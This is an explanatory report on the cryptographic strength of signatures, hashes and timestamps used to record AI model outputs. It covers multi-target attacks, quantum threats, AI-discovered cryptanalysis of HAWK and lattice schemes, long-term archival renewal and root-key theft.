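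A higher target also leaves a margin for better attacks. Cryptanalysts reduced the work needed to find a SHA-1 collision from 2^80 hash computations to about 2^61, a loss of 19 bits of security. If SHA-256 lost 19 bits, finding a collision would still take about 20,000 years at the Bitcoin network's hash rate. This margin matters for hash functions because their strength is only an estimate. It matters less for the proven part of a proof system's security, which better attacks cannot reduce as long as the proof's assumptions hold. It may therefore be safer to rely on 100 proven bits than on 128 conjectured ones.

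Verifiers can also shorten the time available for an attack by sending a salt, as they can for a Merkle tree. If the prover must put the salt at the start of the proof's transcript and finish within six hours, the state's chance of forging a 100-bit proof falls from one in four to about 1 in 58,000. But this works only when the verifier is in contact with the prover, so it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished proof.

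### Attacking many records at once

Sometimes an attacker doesn't care which record it forges. Suppose a log has 2^40 entries, about a trillion, and identifies each by the first 128 bits of its SHA-256 digest. Replacing one particular entry takes about 2^128 trials. Replacing any entry takes only 2^88, because the forger can compare each trial with the whole list. At the Bitcoin network's hashing speed, the first attack would take 11 billion years and the second three and a half days.

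Full 256-bit digests solve the problem, since matching any of the 2^40 entries would still take 2^216 trials. Adding each entry's number to the data before hashing also solves it, because each trial can then match only one entry.

Secret keys in chips have the same weakness. If ten million chips each hold a 128-bit key and all compute a tag for the same known message, an attacker can test each guessed key against all ten million tags. At Bitcoin's speed, finding one of the keys would take about 1,100 years instead of 11 billion. Designers can avoid this by including each chip's serial number in the message or using 256-bit keys.

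Other attacks gain less from a large number of targets. A collision search already compares every pair of digests. In the bound for succinct proofs, Q counts all the attacker's hashes across all the false statements it tries to prove. For elliptic-curve keys, finding any one of a million secret keys is about as hard as finding a particular one, and finding all of them takes only about a thousand times as long.

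### What a quantum computer would break

Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search N possibilities in about √N steps. This would reduce a second-preimage search on SHA-256 from 2^256 steps to 2^128. The steps have to run one after another, so a hundred machines would finish only ten times sooner than one. Known quantum methods for finding collisions need about 2^85 steps in theory, but only with a similarly large quantum memory.

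Quantum attacks also weaken hash-based proofs only modestly. A quantum prover could use Grover's method to search for lucky challenges, so Sable's 103.4 bits would correspond to about 2^52 quantum evaluations of the hash function. At three evaluations per second, roughly the speed of the hardware in the estimates below, this would take about 39 million years.

A large enough quantum computer would completely break elliptic-curve signatures. Anyone who had one could use Peter Shor's algorithm, which computes discrete logarithms in polynomial time, to work out a signer's private key from the public one. NanoZK and zkLLMPoT would fail for the same reason.

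Researchers have repeatedly lowered their estimates of the quantum computer an attacker would need. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a 2017 estimate for breaking Bitcoin's 256-bit curve was 2.3 × 10^11 Toffoli gates, the main measure of work in such calculations, and a 2022 estimate by Webber and colleagues was 317 million physical qubits. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush and colleagues reduced these figures to at most 90 million Toffoli gates and fewer than half a million physical qubits. P-256, the curve in Sharif's draft for signing model records, is the same size, so breaking it should take similar resources.

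In 2025, Craig Gidney lowered the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048, another common signature method, from 20 million to fewer than a million (Jacobs, *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*). The French company Alice & Bob has since published a still lower estimate for the Bitcoin curve (UA.News, *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*).

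| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webber and colleagues, 2022 | 256-bit curve | 317 million | 1 hour |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | minutes |
| Alice & Bob, 2026 | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | 62 minutes |

These estimates depend on different assumptions about hardware. Alice & Bob's estimate is the most speculative. It assumes qubits that avoid one kind of error for 100 years, whereas the company has achieved 44 minutes, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. Quantum computers in 2026 have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and *Quantum Horizon* stresses that no existing machine can break these keys.

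Babbush and colleagues kept their circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof of the circuits' properties, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). In June, another team openly published a construction that needs comparable resources. In July, *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presented a machine-checked account, written with AI agents, of the attack on P-256, including its probability of success and the resources it needs.

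In 2024 NIST published replacement algorithms and recommended phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030, Jacobs reports. A June 2026 memo from the Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The memo calls for the remaining systems to follow by 2035.

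### AI systems that find attacks

The replacement signatures are newer than the ones they replace, and AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in this kind of scheme, most clearly in HAWK. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) would allow a faster attack, but left open whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, and Anthropic announced the attack in July 2026.

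Anthropic says the attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The attack took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*. HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers offered as a target, and The Hacker News notes that the versions meant for use are HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. Those remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their claimed strength. The HAWK team then withdrew the scheme from NIST's process, according to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026).

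Anthropic published code that demonstrates the HAWK attack. The AES result makes the best attack on seven of the cipher's ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster. It is harder to check than the HAWK attack because an attacker would still need 2^105 chosen messages, and two researchers spent nearly a month on it before they were convinced it was correct. Anthropic also reports improving attacks on SHA-1 and Poseidon, each by a factor of less than ten, or about three bits, but has not published the details. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) reports two findings that its researchers believe are new: a way to recover keys from an encryption scheme called SpoC, and an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI.

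On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. People are about to adopt both schemes. ML-DSA is NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, and Sharif's draft names it as a future option.

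The concrete numbers are reassuring, even though an asymptotic definition would treat this as serious damage. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that a group of independent cryptographers found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of either standard. The attack gains its advantage as the blocks in the lattice get larger, but both standards keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks for extra security. Anthropic, quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), calls the method "dramatically slower" than existing attacks at real key sizes. The company still has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before.

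*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) gives a quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to learning with errors, the standard lattice problem. The algorithm does not break learning with errors, because it needs more quantum samples than the known reductions can supply. The paper's author discloses that ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found the main result.

Developers who sign long-lived records can avoid lattices. The security of hash-based signatures depends only on a hash function, and NIST standardised one such scheme, SLH-DSA, in 2024. Its smallest signature is 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. The extra size hardly matters for one signature on a two-terabyte model, but a service that signed every answer would add almost eight kilobytes to each. A developer can also sign with two unrelated schemes and have verifiers require both signatures, so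 that a forger has to break both. The review group recommends such combinations, along with systems in which users can quickly replace a broken algorithm.

### Keeping a record for decades

Digests remain reliable for longer than signatures. Once a developer has published a Merkle root, it can cheat only with a collision it prepared beforehand or a second preimage. An MD5 digest verifiably published in 1995 is still good evidence of what a file contained, because the first known MD5 collisions date from 2004.

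This argument depends on being able to prove the date. A signature does not prove when the signer made it, and someone who breaks the key in 2035 can sign a new record and date it 2026. Sharif's draft relies on timestamping services for this, but those services sign their timestamps too. Archives can preserve the evidence by renewing it:

1. In 2026 the developer sends the signed root to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result.
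2. In 2031, while the old signatures are still secure, an archive collects the record, the developer's signature, the first timestamp and the certificates needed to check them. It has a service timestamp the whole bundle with a hash-based signature.
3. In 2045 a court checks the 2031 timestamp, which proves that the bundle existed at a time when nobody could forge the older signatures. The court can then rely on the first timestamp and its date of 2026.

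The archive has to renew the timestamp before anyone breaks the old signature. If it waits too long, a forger can produce a complete set of 2026 documents, and nobody can tell the genuine ones from the forgeries by their signatures alone.

If the hash function is getting weak, the archive also needs the original data. A new timestamp on an old digest proves only that the digest existed, so the archive must hash the data again with a stronger function. For 1,024 checkpoints of two terabytes each, this takes about 24 days at one gigabyte per second, or less if several machines share the work. A regulator who kept only the roots cannot rehash the data. The developer would have to supply the new roots, and an inspector would have to confirm that they come from the same data. Without that check, a developer who had prepared a collision years earlier could switch to the other version.

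### The weakest part

An attacker will usually target the part that is easiest to defeat, which is seldom the hash function. In Sharif's draft, a root key that lasts for years signs the keys for individual models, which in turn sign shorter-lived keys for outputs. Sharif acknowledges that anyone who obtains the root key can forge the entire chain. He recommends replacing the output keys at least monthly, which limits the damage if one is stolen but does not protect the root key.

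Long-lived root keys would also be natural targets for an early quantum computer. Such a machine might be slow, but Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, points out that breaking even one key a month could be catastrophic.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody steals a developer's root key. Over ten years the chance is about 9.6 percent, or 2^-3.4, and replacing SHA-256 with a 512-bit hash function would not change that. Using three keys in separate places and requiring signatures from any two would help more. If thefts were independent, the chance of losing two keys in the same year would be about 1 in 3,400. They may not be independent in practice, since all three keys might be stored on the same model of device, with the same flaw.

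Keys inside AI chips are harder to protect because the owner, who may be the suspected cheat, has the chip and may be able to extract the key. A stolen key produces valid signatures, so a verifier who checks only the signatures will accept them. A regulator can limit the damage by giving each chip its own key, so that breaking one chip does not let an attacker sign for the others. It can also limit the damage by comparing the signed logs with evidence that does not depend on the chips, such as a data centre's electricity use.
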